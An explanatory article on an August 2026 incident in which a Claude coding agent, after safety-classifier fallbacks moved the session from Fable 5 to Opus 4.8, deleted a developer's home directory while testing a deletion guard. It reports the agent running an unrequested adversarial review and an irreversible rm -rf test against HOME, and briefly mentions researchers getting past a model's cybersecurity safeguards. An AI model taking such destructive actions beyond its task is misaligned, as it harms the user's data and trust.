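# How Claude deleted Sebastien Guillemot's home directory in August 2026

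## What happened to Guillemot's machine

In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, deleted the home directory of Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer who had asked it for a way to clean up temporary files. Claude had written a deletion script with a safeguard against removing anything else. It ran the script on the home directory to prove that the safeguard worked, and the script deleted the files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* put the loss at 700 gigabytes and a week of work. Shortly before the error, Anthropic's safety system had twice moved the session to a less capable version of Claude, and the outlet raised the possibility in its headline that this move had contributed.

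Nearly everything known about the event comes from one nine-post thread that Guillemot (2026) published on X on 26 August. The first post included a screenshot. The press reports build on that thread.

### Agents, folders and models

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files on a computer. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the user's messages, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and applies any limits the user or developer has set. Guillemot did not name his harness. The most likely one is Anthropic's Claude Code, since it runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands), and he wrote that he leaves agents open in one and posted a picture of terminal output.

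An agent of this kind ordinarily has the same permissions on the machine as the person who started it, so it can delete any file that person can. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, explains in *Coding Agent Horror Stories* that the agent's commands go through the developer's own shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and that the agent has no separate identity on the system.

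On Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems, the home directory is the folder that holds a user's own files and settings. For a developer, that usually includes source code, tool configurations, keys for logging in to servers and a lot of installed software. The shell stores the folder's location in a variable (a named value) called HOME and accepts ~ as shorthand for that location. The folder /tmp is normally outside the home directory. Programs on the machine share it for temporary files, which users don't expect to keep.

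The command rm -rf deletes a folder and everything in it. The "r" extends the deletion to all subfolders, the "f" suppresses confirmation prompts, and the files do not go to a recycle bin. The danger depends on the path that follows the command. In a script that path is often a variable, and the command deletes whatever folder the variable refers to when it runs.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder. For example, a link in /tmp can point to a project in the home directory. A clean-up program that follows the link instead of just removing it will delete the project.

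Three versions of Claude appear in the story. Fable 5 is the strongest, followed by Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to WinFuture's *Maulkorb statt Cyberwaffe* (2026), ordinary users got it with filters because the unfiltered version was considered a potential cyberweapon and reserved for public authorities. Safety classifiers do part of that filtering. They are smaller AI systems that check what a model reads and writes for signs of misuse. Guillemot wrote only "Fable", but the timing and the press coverage both point to Fable 5.

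### The session as Guillemot told it

Guillemot used many agents, and they were filling his disk with gigabytes of leftovers in /tmp. To stop this, he asked Fable for what he called a sandbox mechanism, which would give each agent its own temporary part of /tmp. A sandbox usually means a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files and services it has been given. Guillemot gave disk space as his reason for the request, and he did not mention wanting to protect the rest of the machine from his agents.

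The hard part was knowing when to delete the folders. Fable pointed out that Guillemot might leave an agent open for a week, and the clean-up could then remove files the agent still needed. It proposed a script that would detect which agents were still running and postpone deleting their folders. Guillemot thought this reasonable until he saw the code, which recognised running agents partly by "ugly parsing of command line arguments". Command-line arguments are the words typed after a program's name to start it. They vary with the program and how people use it, so a script that reads them tends to accumulate special cases. Guillemot told Fable that the script felt over-complicated.

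"This is where things went wrong," Guillemot wrote. Fable responded with an adversarial review of its design, looking for ways the design could fail or be defeated. Guillemot stressed that he had not asked for one. The review triggered the safety classifier twice. Each time, an automatic mechanism switched the session to a less capable model and re-ran the blocked request, first on Opus 5 and then on Opus 4.8.

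Opus 4.8 then found a real hazard. A symbolic link in /tmp might cause the clean-up to delete the data it pointed to, outside /tmp. To prevent this, Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" delete script, meant to delete only things in /tmp. A natural way to test such a script is to attempt a forbidden deletion and check that the script blocks it. Opus 4.8 did this with HOME as the target, though a dummy folder with a few worthless files would have worked as well. Either the script failed to block the deletion or another step of the test went wrong, and the home directory was deleted.

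According to Guillemot, the script could not delete /tmp but deleted everything else it tried to. His machine still held the junk he had wanted to remove and the session logs, where the harness records the conversation and the commands. He said he had lost his "entire dev machine", which is imprecise because the operating system is mostly outside the home directory, and an agent with an ordinary user's permissions could not have deleted it.

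The thread contains no explanation of how the logs survived. By default, Claude Code keeps them in a hidden folder inside the home directory, so a complete deletion should have removed them too. Perhaps the deletion stopped partway, or the harness, which was still running, wrote them out again. Guillemot may also have kept them somewhere else.

The thread also doesn't include the time of the accident. The eight posts after the first all carry the same time, 15:26 UTC on 26 August, so Guillemot evidently wrote them in advance and published them together. The eighth already describes how Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had pieced files together from fragments on the disk, while many others existed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The deletion therefore happened some hours or days earlier, and the first post's statement "It's all gone" was no longer quite true when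 he posted it.

TEAMZ's short biography, *Sebastien Guillemot*, describes Guillemot as co-founder and chief technology officer of the blockchain company dcSpark, co-founder of Paima Studios, and a former member of the engineering department at EMURGO, another blockchain firm. WebX's *Sebastien Guillemot* (2023), from a conference in Japan, describes Paima as the maker of a framework for games that run on blockchains. Guillemot wrote that he had used the lost environment for many years.

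### What the press added

Tom's Hardware published its report on 28 August, two days after the thread. It added the 700 GB figure, the week of work and, in its headline, the phrase "fatal variable collision". It also described the adversarial review in more detail than Guillemot had, reporting that Fable started a new copy of itself to check its own findings.

Two more reports followed on the same day. 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика*, a Russian-language article from a Ukrainian outlet, cites Tom's Hardware and describes the collision, in which the model used one variable for both the test and the clean-up afterwards. WinFuture's *KI-Bot läuft Amok, löscht gesamtes 700-GB-System statt Temp-Ordner* (2026), in German, links to the thread and gives the same explanation. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*,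 combined the thread with the Tom's Hardware report for Swedish readers on 30 August. PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*, published in Hungarian on 1 September, embeds Guillemot's first post and otherwise closely follows the Tom's Hardware report.

| Detail | Guillemot's thread | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deleted | No figure | 700 GB, in all five reports |
| Work lost | An environment of many years, with many files recovered | One week's work (Tom's Hardware, WinFuture, 24 Канал) |
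| Symbolic link as the reason for the "safe" script | Yes | Habbe includes it; WinFuture, 24 Канал and PCWPlus leave it out |
| How the files went | The test tried to delete HOME, and the safeguard failed | One variable served both the test and the clean-up (WinFuture, 24 Канал) |
| Attempt to stop the deletion | Not mentioned | Yes, too late (24 Канал, PCWPlus) |
| Daily backup | Not mentioned | None (WinFuture, 24 Канал) |

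The five reports, from at least four countries, are worth little more than one as confirmation, because four of them appear to draw on the fifth, by Tom's Hardware. 24 Канал and Habbe credit it openly. PCWPlus tells the story in the same order and with the same asides. WinFuture cites only the thread, but like Tom's Hardware it mentions a new copy of the model that checks the first one's code, a detail missing from Guillemot's posts. The details Tom's Hardware added may still be true, but the 700 GB and the shared variable rest on whatever its reporter saw, and ultimately on Guillemot's word.

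The screenshot is the most likely source of the detail about the variable. Campbell (2026), who shared the first post on Mastodon, described the picture as terminal output "explaining the disastrous mistake". Such an explanation would naturally mention a variable with two uses, and the agent itself probably wrote it after the files were deleted. If so, the most specific technical claim in the coverage is a model's account of its own error, which could be wrong but would be easy to check against the script. Guillemot may also have given the detail in a reply under the thread. Neither source has a confirmed link to the press reports.

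The source of the 700 GB figure is less clear. It could come from the same screenshot, from a reply, or from a comparison of free disk space before and after. Reports also differ on what it measures. Tom's Hardware gives it in a headline as the size of the home directory. PCWPlus gives it as the amount deleted by the time Guillemot stopped the process, which would leave open how much the directory had held. The only week mentioned in the thread is how long an agent might stay open in a terminal, so the reporter may have learned about the lost week of work elsewhere. That loss is compatible with the thread, because if Guillemot regularly uploaded his code to GitHub, his most recent work would have been the part without a copy.

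Some details changed in the news coverage. Tom's Hardware wrote that Fable had started the review "perhaps because the script involved hard deletion of data". WinFuture dropped the "perhaps" and made the deletion of data the reason the safety system classed the task as risky. Guillemot gave no reason for the review or for the classifier's reaction. PCWPlus reported the switch from Opus 5 to 4.8 but omitted the earlier downgrade from Fable. It also called the lost folder the user's root directory, a term that on Unix-like systems means the top of the entire file system. WinFuture's headline said a whole "system" was deleted. The short description of 24 Канал's article blamed an automatic update of the AI's version, although the article itself correctly described a downgrade.

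### Fable or Opus 4.8

Guillemot opened his first post with "Bad news: Fable nuked my entire dev machine", but by his later account Fable was no longer running when the deletion happened. He reported in his fifth post that the session had moved from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, and in his sixth that Opus 4.8 wrote the "safe" script and tried it on HOME.

The later posts are a better guide than the first. They describe the session step by step and distinguish what Fable did from what Opus 4.8 did, while the first post only summarizes it. Guillemot had opened the session with Fable, given it the task and discussed the design with it, and the model then changed within the same conversation without any action on his part. He could easily have used "Fable" in the first post as the name for whatever was running in his terminal. The next sentence of that post uses "Claude", which covers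 all three models. He did not say whether he noticed the switches at the time or found them in the logs afterwards.

The first post also differs from the later ones on what Claude was testing. There, Claude was testing "a sandbox it was building", and the sandbox failed. By the sixth post, it was testing the delete script, a smaller tool that came out of the review. The script was most likely part of the sandbox scheme, which would make the two versions consistent. But anyone who saw only the first post, which circulated on Mastodon and was embedded in the Hungarian article, would have come away with the wrong model and a vague idea of the test.

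According to Guillemot, Fable designed the original scheme and started the review that set off the classifier. It is unclear from the thread how much of the code that ran at the end was Fable's. Tom's Hardware reported that Opus 4.8 "proceeded to run the safety test", which could suggest that the test was already planned, but Guillemot attributed both the script and the test to Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's silence and the missing records

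No public reply from Anthropic has been found. Guillemot mentions no contact with the company in his thread, and the reports in WinFuture, 24 Канал and PCWPlus quote no statement from it. It is unknown whether Anthropic answered him privately. The lack of a public reply matters especially for the account of the two switches, because Anthropic runs the classifier and is best placed to say what triggered it.

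Guillemot's permission settings are the largest unknown on his side. By default, Claude Code asks for confirmation before each shell command, as Docker explains, but a user can turn this off with the option --dangerously-skip-permissions. If Guillemot left the confirmations on, he probably approved the test that deleted his home directory, perhaps without seeing what it would do, since a request to run a script doesn't necessarily show every command inside it. If he turned them off, nobody looked at the command before it ran. He reportedly tried to stop the deletion, but this shows at most that he noticed it in progress, which could have happened under either setting.

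He has not published the script as text either. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard allowed the home directory to be deleted, according to the thread, or the clean-up after the test deleted it, according to press reports. Smaller details are also missing: the operating system, the date of the accident, and how much data was permanently lost.

A full log of the session would resolve most of these questions. It should show which model wrote each line, when the classifier intervened, and whether anyone approved the last command. Guillemot probably still has it, because the session logs were among the few things on the machine that survived.

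## Why the session moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the best human experts, and Anthropic offers it only to selected partners. In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that a less capable model would answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, a switch the company calls a fallback.

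### What sets off a classifier

The classifiers check everything the model reads, not only the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services. A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user never typed, and any of it can cause a block. This can happen on the first message of a session because, according to *Model configuration* in Anthropic's Claude Code manual, the first request already includes the project's standing instructions and a summary of recent file changes. If the project contains security or biology material, these alone can trip a classifier.

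Since Guillemot had not asked for the review, the text that caused the blocks was presumably Claude's own.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds the biology classifier by writing rules that separate allowed from restricted content, developing training data from those rules and training the classifier on that data. The cybersecurity check on Opus 5 has two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. On every request, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Anything the probe flags goes to another model, trained to judge both the input and the output. Fable 5's cybersecurity check may well work the same way.

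As of October 2026, Anthropic's help page lists four kinds of requests that can cause a fallback from Fable 5. All four had been restricted since June.

- Offensive cybersecurity covers malware, attack tools and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.
- Biology covers virology, toxicology, drug design and similar work that could serve either medicine or a weapon.
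- Distillation means extracting a model's abilities, for instance by recording its reasoning, to train a competing model.
- Frontier model development covers a narrow set of tasks, such as building the infrastructure for training a large language model across many machines.

Deleting files is not on the list. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop people from using Claude to harm others, and the harness has separate checks for scripts that might wipe the user's own disk. Tom's Hardware misunderstood this when it wrote that Anthropic's harness "deemed the script risky enough to downgrade the model", and WinFuture gave much the same mistaken explanation. Switching to a weaker model would also be unlikely to make a risky deletion safer.

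The list may not be exhaustive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers who build on its models, includes a "general harms" category for other areas of the usage policy, and some blocks have no category. File deletion could therefore conceivably trigger a block, but nothing in Anthropic's documentation suggests that it does.

The adversarial review is a more likely trigger, and Guillemot himself blamed it rather than the script. He did not name the category, and no public record shows which classifier fired. The review may have triggered a classifier because searching for ways to defeat a sandbox resembles the early stages of an attack on one. For example, attackers have long planted symbolic links in shared temporary folders to trick a program into overwriting or deleting a file elsewhere, and a reviewer who checks what such a link could do to a clean-up script is looking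 for the same weakness.

A block of this kind could have been intended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are clearly about cybersecurity but could be defensive, such as finding vulnerabilities. Guillemot was doing nothing wrong, but Anthropic may not have wanted Fable 5 to do thorough security reviews of scripts like his for the general public.

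### From a flagged request to a different model

Claude Code shows a notice in the transcript when a flagged request has gone to an Opus model. The response also has a label showing which model wrote it, according to the help page. The work continues without any action from the user.

A block can also come partway through an answer. On Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' software uses to access Claude, the replacement model can then continue from the text already written. It does not receive the blocked model's private reasoning from that answer or any unfinished command. Anthropic has not said whether Claude Code handles interrupted answers the same way.

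After the switch, the session stays on the weaker model. The flagged text is still part of the conversation, so the original model would probably hit the same block again. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that resubmitting a refused request to the same model only produces another refusal. The API keeps a record of which model took over for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. Anthropic says this avoids paying for attempts that would predictably fail.

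In Claude Code, a user can return to the original model with the command /model, but according to the help page, the same safeguards may interrupt again unless the user edits the earlier message. If nobody switches back, the session stays on the new model, even for work unrelated to what the classifier found. A flag raised during a design review could therefore affect which model wrote and tested Guillemot's delete script.

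Claude Code switches models automatically by default, but users can change the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged" to "Ask each time" in the configuration menu. Claude Code then pauses at a flagged request, and the user can either accept the other model or edit the prompt and try again. According to the November 2026 manual, Claude Code may prompt users to choose a setting the first time a flag would cause a switch, but it is unclear whether it already did so in August. Guillemot did not mention the setting.

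The "Ask each time" setting might not have prevented the switch. Tom's Hardware reported that Fable ran the review in a new copy of itself, which in Claude Code would normally be a subagent, a separate instance that handles part of a task and reports back. Until version 2.1.318, a flagged subagent switched models even if the user had chosen "Ask each time". That version came out after the incident, because Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) dates the earlier version 2.1.258 to 1 September.

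A subagent would also complicate Guillemot's account. As Bricken and colleagues explain, only the subagent that hits a refusal moves to Opus, and the rest of the session continues on Fable. For Opus 4.8 to have written the delete script, one of three things must have happened. The review may have run in the main conversation rather than in a subagent. A classifier may have flagged the main conversation too, perhaps when the review's findings came back. Or Opus 4.8 may have written and tested the script as the subagent while Fable ran the main session, in which case Guillemot's first post, which blamed Fable, would be slightly more accurate than it seems.

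Developers who build software directly on the API, however, have to configure fallback themselves, and without it a flagged request ends in a refusal. If Guillemot used a harness other than Claude Code, whoever built or configured it had chosen to allow the switches.

### Two steps instead of one

Under Anthropic's rules, a cybersecurity flag on Fable 5 moves the session directly to Opus 4.8. This session stopped at Opus 5 first, which does not match the simplest explanation, that a cybersecurity classifier flagged the review.

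At launch, every fallback from Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, but the rules changed a month before the incident. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, it announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that biology requests blocked on Fable 5 would now go to Opus 5, and that flagged requests on Opus 5 would go to Opus 4.8. Claude Code began choosing the replacement model by category in version 2.1.219, which came out the same day, according to Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026).

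| Flag | 9 June to 23 July | From 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, on Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology, on Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development, on Fable 5 | Hidden limits at first, then Opus 4.8 | Not specified |
| Cybersecurity, on Opus 5 | Not yet released | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology, on Opus 5 | Not yet released | Refusal |

An outdated copy of Claude Code can't explain the extra step. Opus 5 required version 2.1.219 or later, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), so any copy that could run Opus 5 also had the new rules.

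Anthropic has a reason to skip Opus 5 for cybersecurity, since many requests blocked on Fable 5 would also be blocked on Opus 5. Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, though it is much worse at exploiting them. In a report on its evaluations of Opus 5, Anthropic says the model has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code.

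Under the published rules, the session could have moved through Opus 5 if it was flagged for something other than cybersecurity on Fable 5, then for cybersecurity on Opus 5. Biology is the documented case of the first kind of flag, but it is hard to see what in a clean-up script would look like biology. Anthropic had also just narrowed its biology classifier. The update, announced on 7 August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A false alarm was still possible, particularly if the agent had read unrelated files.

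A flag for frontier model development could also have caused the switch, since the task at least involved managing AI agents. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that, by October, such flags on the newer Opus 5.5 switched the conversation to Opus 5. Flags on Fable 5 may have been handled the same way in August. But this classifier is supposed to cover specialised work like training infrastructure and chip design, which is very different from tidying /tmp.

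A custom setup would explain the sequence more simply. Developers on the API can name up to three replacement models, which the system tries in order. If the list had Opus 5 first and Opus 4.8 second, a single cybersecurity request that both Fable 5 and Opus 5 blocked would produce the two steps Guillemot described. This would mean that he was not using Claude Code in the ordinary way, which is possible.

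The move to Opus 5 may instead have been caused by billing. Depending on the subscription, Claude Code may ask users mid-session to agree to pay extra for Fable. If they dismiss the question, the session continues on their default model, which in late August was Opus 5 on several plans. Guillemot would then have mistaken a billing-related switch for a safety block. This seems less likely, because he said specifically that the classifier had fired twice, and he had the logs.

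The step from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 is easier to explain. Opus 5's safeguards allow reading code for flaws, so that alone should not have caused the switch. They block penetration testing (simulating an attack on a system), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities. An agent could have triggered them by going from listing ways around the sandbox to writing code that tried them. This would have been uncommon, since Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

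### The safety margin

Anthropic knew that its classifiers would block harmless work. In its account of the cybersecurity safeguards, it places requests on a scale from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Because a classifier makes mistakes in both directions, a threshold set exactly where the ambiguous requests begin would let some harmful ones through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold closer to the benign end, and calls the range between the threshold and the ambiguous requests the safety margin. The classifier blocks requests in this range even though they are probably harmless.

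The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour will often be something nearly harmless that the classifier was blocking out of caution.

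Anthropic also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, before it had precise classifiers. It estimated that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It therefore accepted many false positives (blocks on harmless requests) and promised to reduce them later.

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all kinds of use, so it is a poor guide to a session like Guillemot's. Anthropic's manual says that penetration testing and other offensive security work trigger fallback frequently, often on the first request. Longer sessions also give the classifiers more text that could trigger them. And the figure predates a change that made blocks more common in the kind of work Guillemot was doing.

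That change followed a dispute with the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

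Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. Eight weeks later, a review of a shell script set off two fallbacks. The July classifier is an obvious possible cause of a block on Fable 5, but no direct evidence links it to this session.

Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that it thinks its cybersecurity blocks are mistaken more often than its blocks in some other areas. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to make repeated attacks on its safeguards expensive. These charges apply to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where Anthropic says false positives were lowest as of September, but not to cybersecurity.

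### Complaints about switching

Some users had complained well before August. Fortune (2026) reported in July that critics found Fable 5's safeguards too strict for many tasks, particularly in coding and cybersecurity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* listed frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions among longtime users' concerns. On the forum Hacker News, the user espeed wrote that Fable 5 "kept downgrading to Opus 4.8 on every prompt", even when the task was to repair security holes that Opus 4.8 had created. The only explanation in the notice was that safety measures had "flagged something in this session".

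That complaint has merit, because fixing a vulnerability and exploiting it both start with finding it. A classifier that is strict about finding vulnerabilities will therefore also send defensive work to a weaker model. If that model writes less secure code, as espeed believed Opus 4.8 did, the safeguard makes some users' software worse. Anthropic answers that a model that finds vulnerabilities for anyone who claims to be fixing them will also find them for attackers. It loosens restrictions on Opus models for security professionals approved through a verification programme, but a developer cleaning up temporary files would have had no reason to apply.

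Users also had reason to wonder whether Anthropic would tell them about every restriction. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic had disclosed in the system card (its report on its tests of the model) that Fable 5 would give users worse answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling them. Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, Anthropic apologized in comments to the magazine Wired and promised to make these safeguards visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8.

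Anthropic's own applications now announce a switch, but software built on the API may not. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that if a block came before any output, the streamed answer began with the replacement model's text, with no separate signal of the change. The response still named the model that produced it, but the application's developer had to check the name and tell the user.

Anthropic defended fallback in its launch post by calling an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This is convincing for a question in a chat window, since a somewhat weaker answer is usually worth more than none. The argument is weaker for a coding agent, because fallback lets a model the user did not pick carry on running commands in the middle of a task, whereas a refusal leaves the files as they are until the user returns. How much this matters depends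 on how differently the models handle destructive actions.

The drawback of pausing is that someone who leaves an agent working overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at a false alarm after ten minutes. Anthropic's default suits that user, and "Ask each time" suits someone who wants to know which model has access to their machine. It is harder to decide whether people who have never seen a fallback should have to find that setting in order to be asked.

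### What has changed since August

Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to Claude Code on 1 September, and the product page for the Fable line is now *Claude Fable 5.2*. More models now use content-based fallback. Opus 5.5 has biology and frontier-development classifiers similar to Fable's, and both send flagged requests to Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, falls back to Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity. Anthropic says it now considers signals of an account's trustworthiness when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, to reduce blocks on legitimate work.

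The "Ask each time" setting now covers subagents, but a flagged subagent fails with an error instead of pausing, and the main agent decides what to do about the unfinished task. To let subagents continue on another model, a user has to allow automatic switching for the whole session.

According to the November manual, Claude Code still uses Opus 4.8 to re-run requests flagged for cybersecurity on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, although Opus 4.8 is now two releases behind the latest Opus model.

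## How a test of a deletion script deleted the home directory

Opus 4.8 wrote the "safe" delete script to keep a deletion from following symbolic links in /tmp to files elsewhere. Such links are dangerous only with some clean-up commands.

### When a deletion follows a link

Suppose an agent's temporary folder, /tmp/agent1, contains a link named `link` that points to the folder /home/dev/project. On Linux, what a delete command removes depends on how the path is written.

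| Command | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf /tmp/agent1` | The temporary folder and the link, but not the project |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agent1/link` | Only the link |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agent1/link/*` | Everything in the project, except items at the top level whose names start with a dot |
| `rm -rf /tmp/agent1/link/old` | The folder `old` inside the project |
| `rm -rf "$(realpath /tmp/agent1/link)"` | The whole project |
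| `find -L /tmp/agent1 -delete` | The project's contents as well as the temporary files |

When rm -rf finds a link inside a folder or at the very end of a path, it removes the link and leaves the destination alone. If the link comes earlier in the path, the operating system follows it before rm deletes anything, as it would for any other command. Adding a slash and an asterisk after the link has the same effect, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the files in the destination. On some systems, a slash alone after the link's name can also cause rm to delete the destination's contents.

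The last two commands in the table follow the link on purpose. `realpath` prints a path's real location, and `-L` tells `find` to treat links to folders as the folders themselves. Windows has other kinds of link that a script can miss. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss of 48,218 files to a clean-up script with this flaw, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies the links as junctions.

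It is unclear whether links were a danger to Guillemot's files. If Fable's clean-up just ran `rm -rf` on each agent's folder, the links were harmless and the extra script was unnecessary. If it resolved the paths first or worked through the contents in some other way, Opus 4.8 was right to treat them as a danger.

### How a guard checks a path

A guard checks whether a path is inside an allowed folder and permits the deletion only if it is. Comparing the text of the two paths isn't enough. The path /tmp/../home/dev starts with /tmp/, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to a home directory. /tmp-old starts with /tmp but is a different folder. And the text of /tmp/agent1/link/old doesn't show that "link" leads to another folder.

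The guard therefore resolves the path first, following each link and each pair of dots to the actual location. It then checks that this location starts with the allowed folder's path followed by a slash. The allowed folder's path must be resolved too. On macOS, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a guard that checked for resolved paths starting with /tmp/ would block the deletion of every temporary file.

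A guard that resolves the whole path checks a link's destination instead of the link, so it always blocks the removal of a leftover link to something outside /tmp. A better guard resolves the folder that contains the link, leaves the last name in the path as it is, and lets rm remove the link.

Even then, another program could swap a folder for a link between the check and the deletion, because /tmp is shared. Resolving the path also doesn't reveal a bind mount, which makes one folder appear in a second place without using a link. Container software uses bind mounts to give a program access to the user's project, so a scheme that gives each agent its own part of /tmp could easily involve them. The rm option `--one-file-system` skips folders on a different file system, but not a bind mount from the same one.

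The home directory is much easier to rule out. Its path normally contains no links and doesn't start with /tmp/, so even a crude text comparison should reject it.

### Two accounts of the test

Guillemot and the press disagree about whether the guard refused the attempt to delete HOME. Guillemot wrote that it "didn't work", and Habbe took this to mean that the script should have stopped the deletion but didn't.

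*Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the most detailed press account. It reports that the test compared the script's targets with /tmp and the home directory, and that the script correctly identified both as too dangerous to delete. The test then had to remove its temporary files. For this clean-up step, Opus 4.8 had reused a variable from the test that still contained the path of the home directory. Tom's Hardware describes the same comparison and mentions the variable collision in its headline.

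The press version seems more likely. A reused variable is an odd detail for a reporter to invent. Guillemot was summarising a technical failure in a few words, and his "it" could refer to the whole test. His first post also describes Claude running rm -rf on the home directory, which fits a clean-up step that called rm directly, bypassing the guard. If the clean-up had used the new script, the guard would have had to block the home directory a second time.

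Some evidence supports Guillemot's version, however. He joked that /tmp was the one thing the script could not delete. A guard with its condition reversed, which takes only one misplaced "not", would behave like that: it would protect everything in /tmp and let the script delete anything else. Even a correct check can fail to stop a deletion, because a shell script normally continues after a failed command unless its author sets it to stop. And 机器之心 adds little independent support for the collision, because it follows the Tom's Hardware story closely, including the mistaken claim that Anthropic's safety system downgrades models over file deletion.

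The screenshot in Guillemot's first post may show which version is right, but Campbell's short description of it fits both. If Tom's Hardware based its account of the collision on the screenshot, then the screenshot supports the press version. A message refusing HOME, printed before the files disappeared, would be good evidence that the guard worked.

### A reconstruction of the collision

Guillemot has not published Opus 4.8's script, so the code below illustrates the press account. Putting `echo` in front of `rm` makes the shell print the delete command instead of running it. The home directory in this example is /home/dev.

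```
guard() {            # usage: guard ALLOWED_FOLDER PATH
  local root resolved
  root=$(realpath -- "$1") || return 1
  resolved=$(realpath -- "$2") || return 1
  case "$resolved" in
    "$root"/?*) return 0 ;;     # inside the allowed folder
    *)          return 1 ;;     # anywhere else
  esac
}

target=$(mktemp -d /tmp/guard-test.XXXXXX)       # target = /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ
guard /tmp "$target" && echo "scratch: allowed"  # target = /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ
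target="$HOME"                                   # target = /home/dev
guard /tmp "$target" || echo "home: refused"     # target = /home/dev
echo rm -rf "$target"                            # target = /home/dev
```

It prints three lines:

```
scratch: allowed
home: refused
rm -rf /home/dev
```

The test creates a temporary folder with `mktemp -d` and stores its path in `target`. The guard correctly allows the deletion of this folder. The test then overwrites `target` with the home directory's path, and the guard correctly refuses it. The last line is meant to delete the temporary folder, but it deletes the home directory because `target` now holds that path.

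Both checks give the right result, so the log would show a successful test followed by a deletion. The final line also looks reasonable by itself. It would have been correct if the test had ended after its first check. A programmer who added the home directory as a second case could easily forget that the clean-up below depended on the old value.

Shell scripts make this mistake easy because a variable is usually visible throughout the script and a path is just text. Other languages offer some protection. For example, Python's `TemporaryDirectory` stores the path of the folder it creates and deletes that folder at the end, even if the programmer has changed other variables since.

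### A safer version of the test

A corrected test can use the same guard without mentioning the home directory:

```
scratch=$(mktemp -d /tmp/guard-test.XXXXXX) || exit 1
readonly scratch                  # scratch = /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ from here on

inside="$scratch/allowed/junk"    # /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ/allowed/junk
outside="$scratch/outside"        # /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ/outside
link="$scratch/allowed/link"      # /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ/allowed/link
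mkdir -p "$inside" "$outside"
ln -s "$outside" "$link"

guard "$scratch/allowed" "$inside"  && echo "inside: allowed"
guard "$scratch/allowed" "$outside" || echo "outside: refused"
guard "$scratch/allowed" "$link"    || echo "link: refused"

case "$scratch" in
  /tmp/guard-test.*) echo rm -rf -- "$scratch" ;;
  *) echo "unexpected path: $scratch" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

The last command it prints is `rm -rf -- /tmp/guard-test.k3F9aQ`, which would delete the test's own folder and nothing else.

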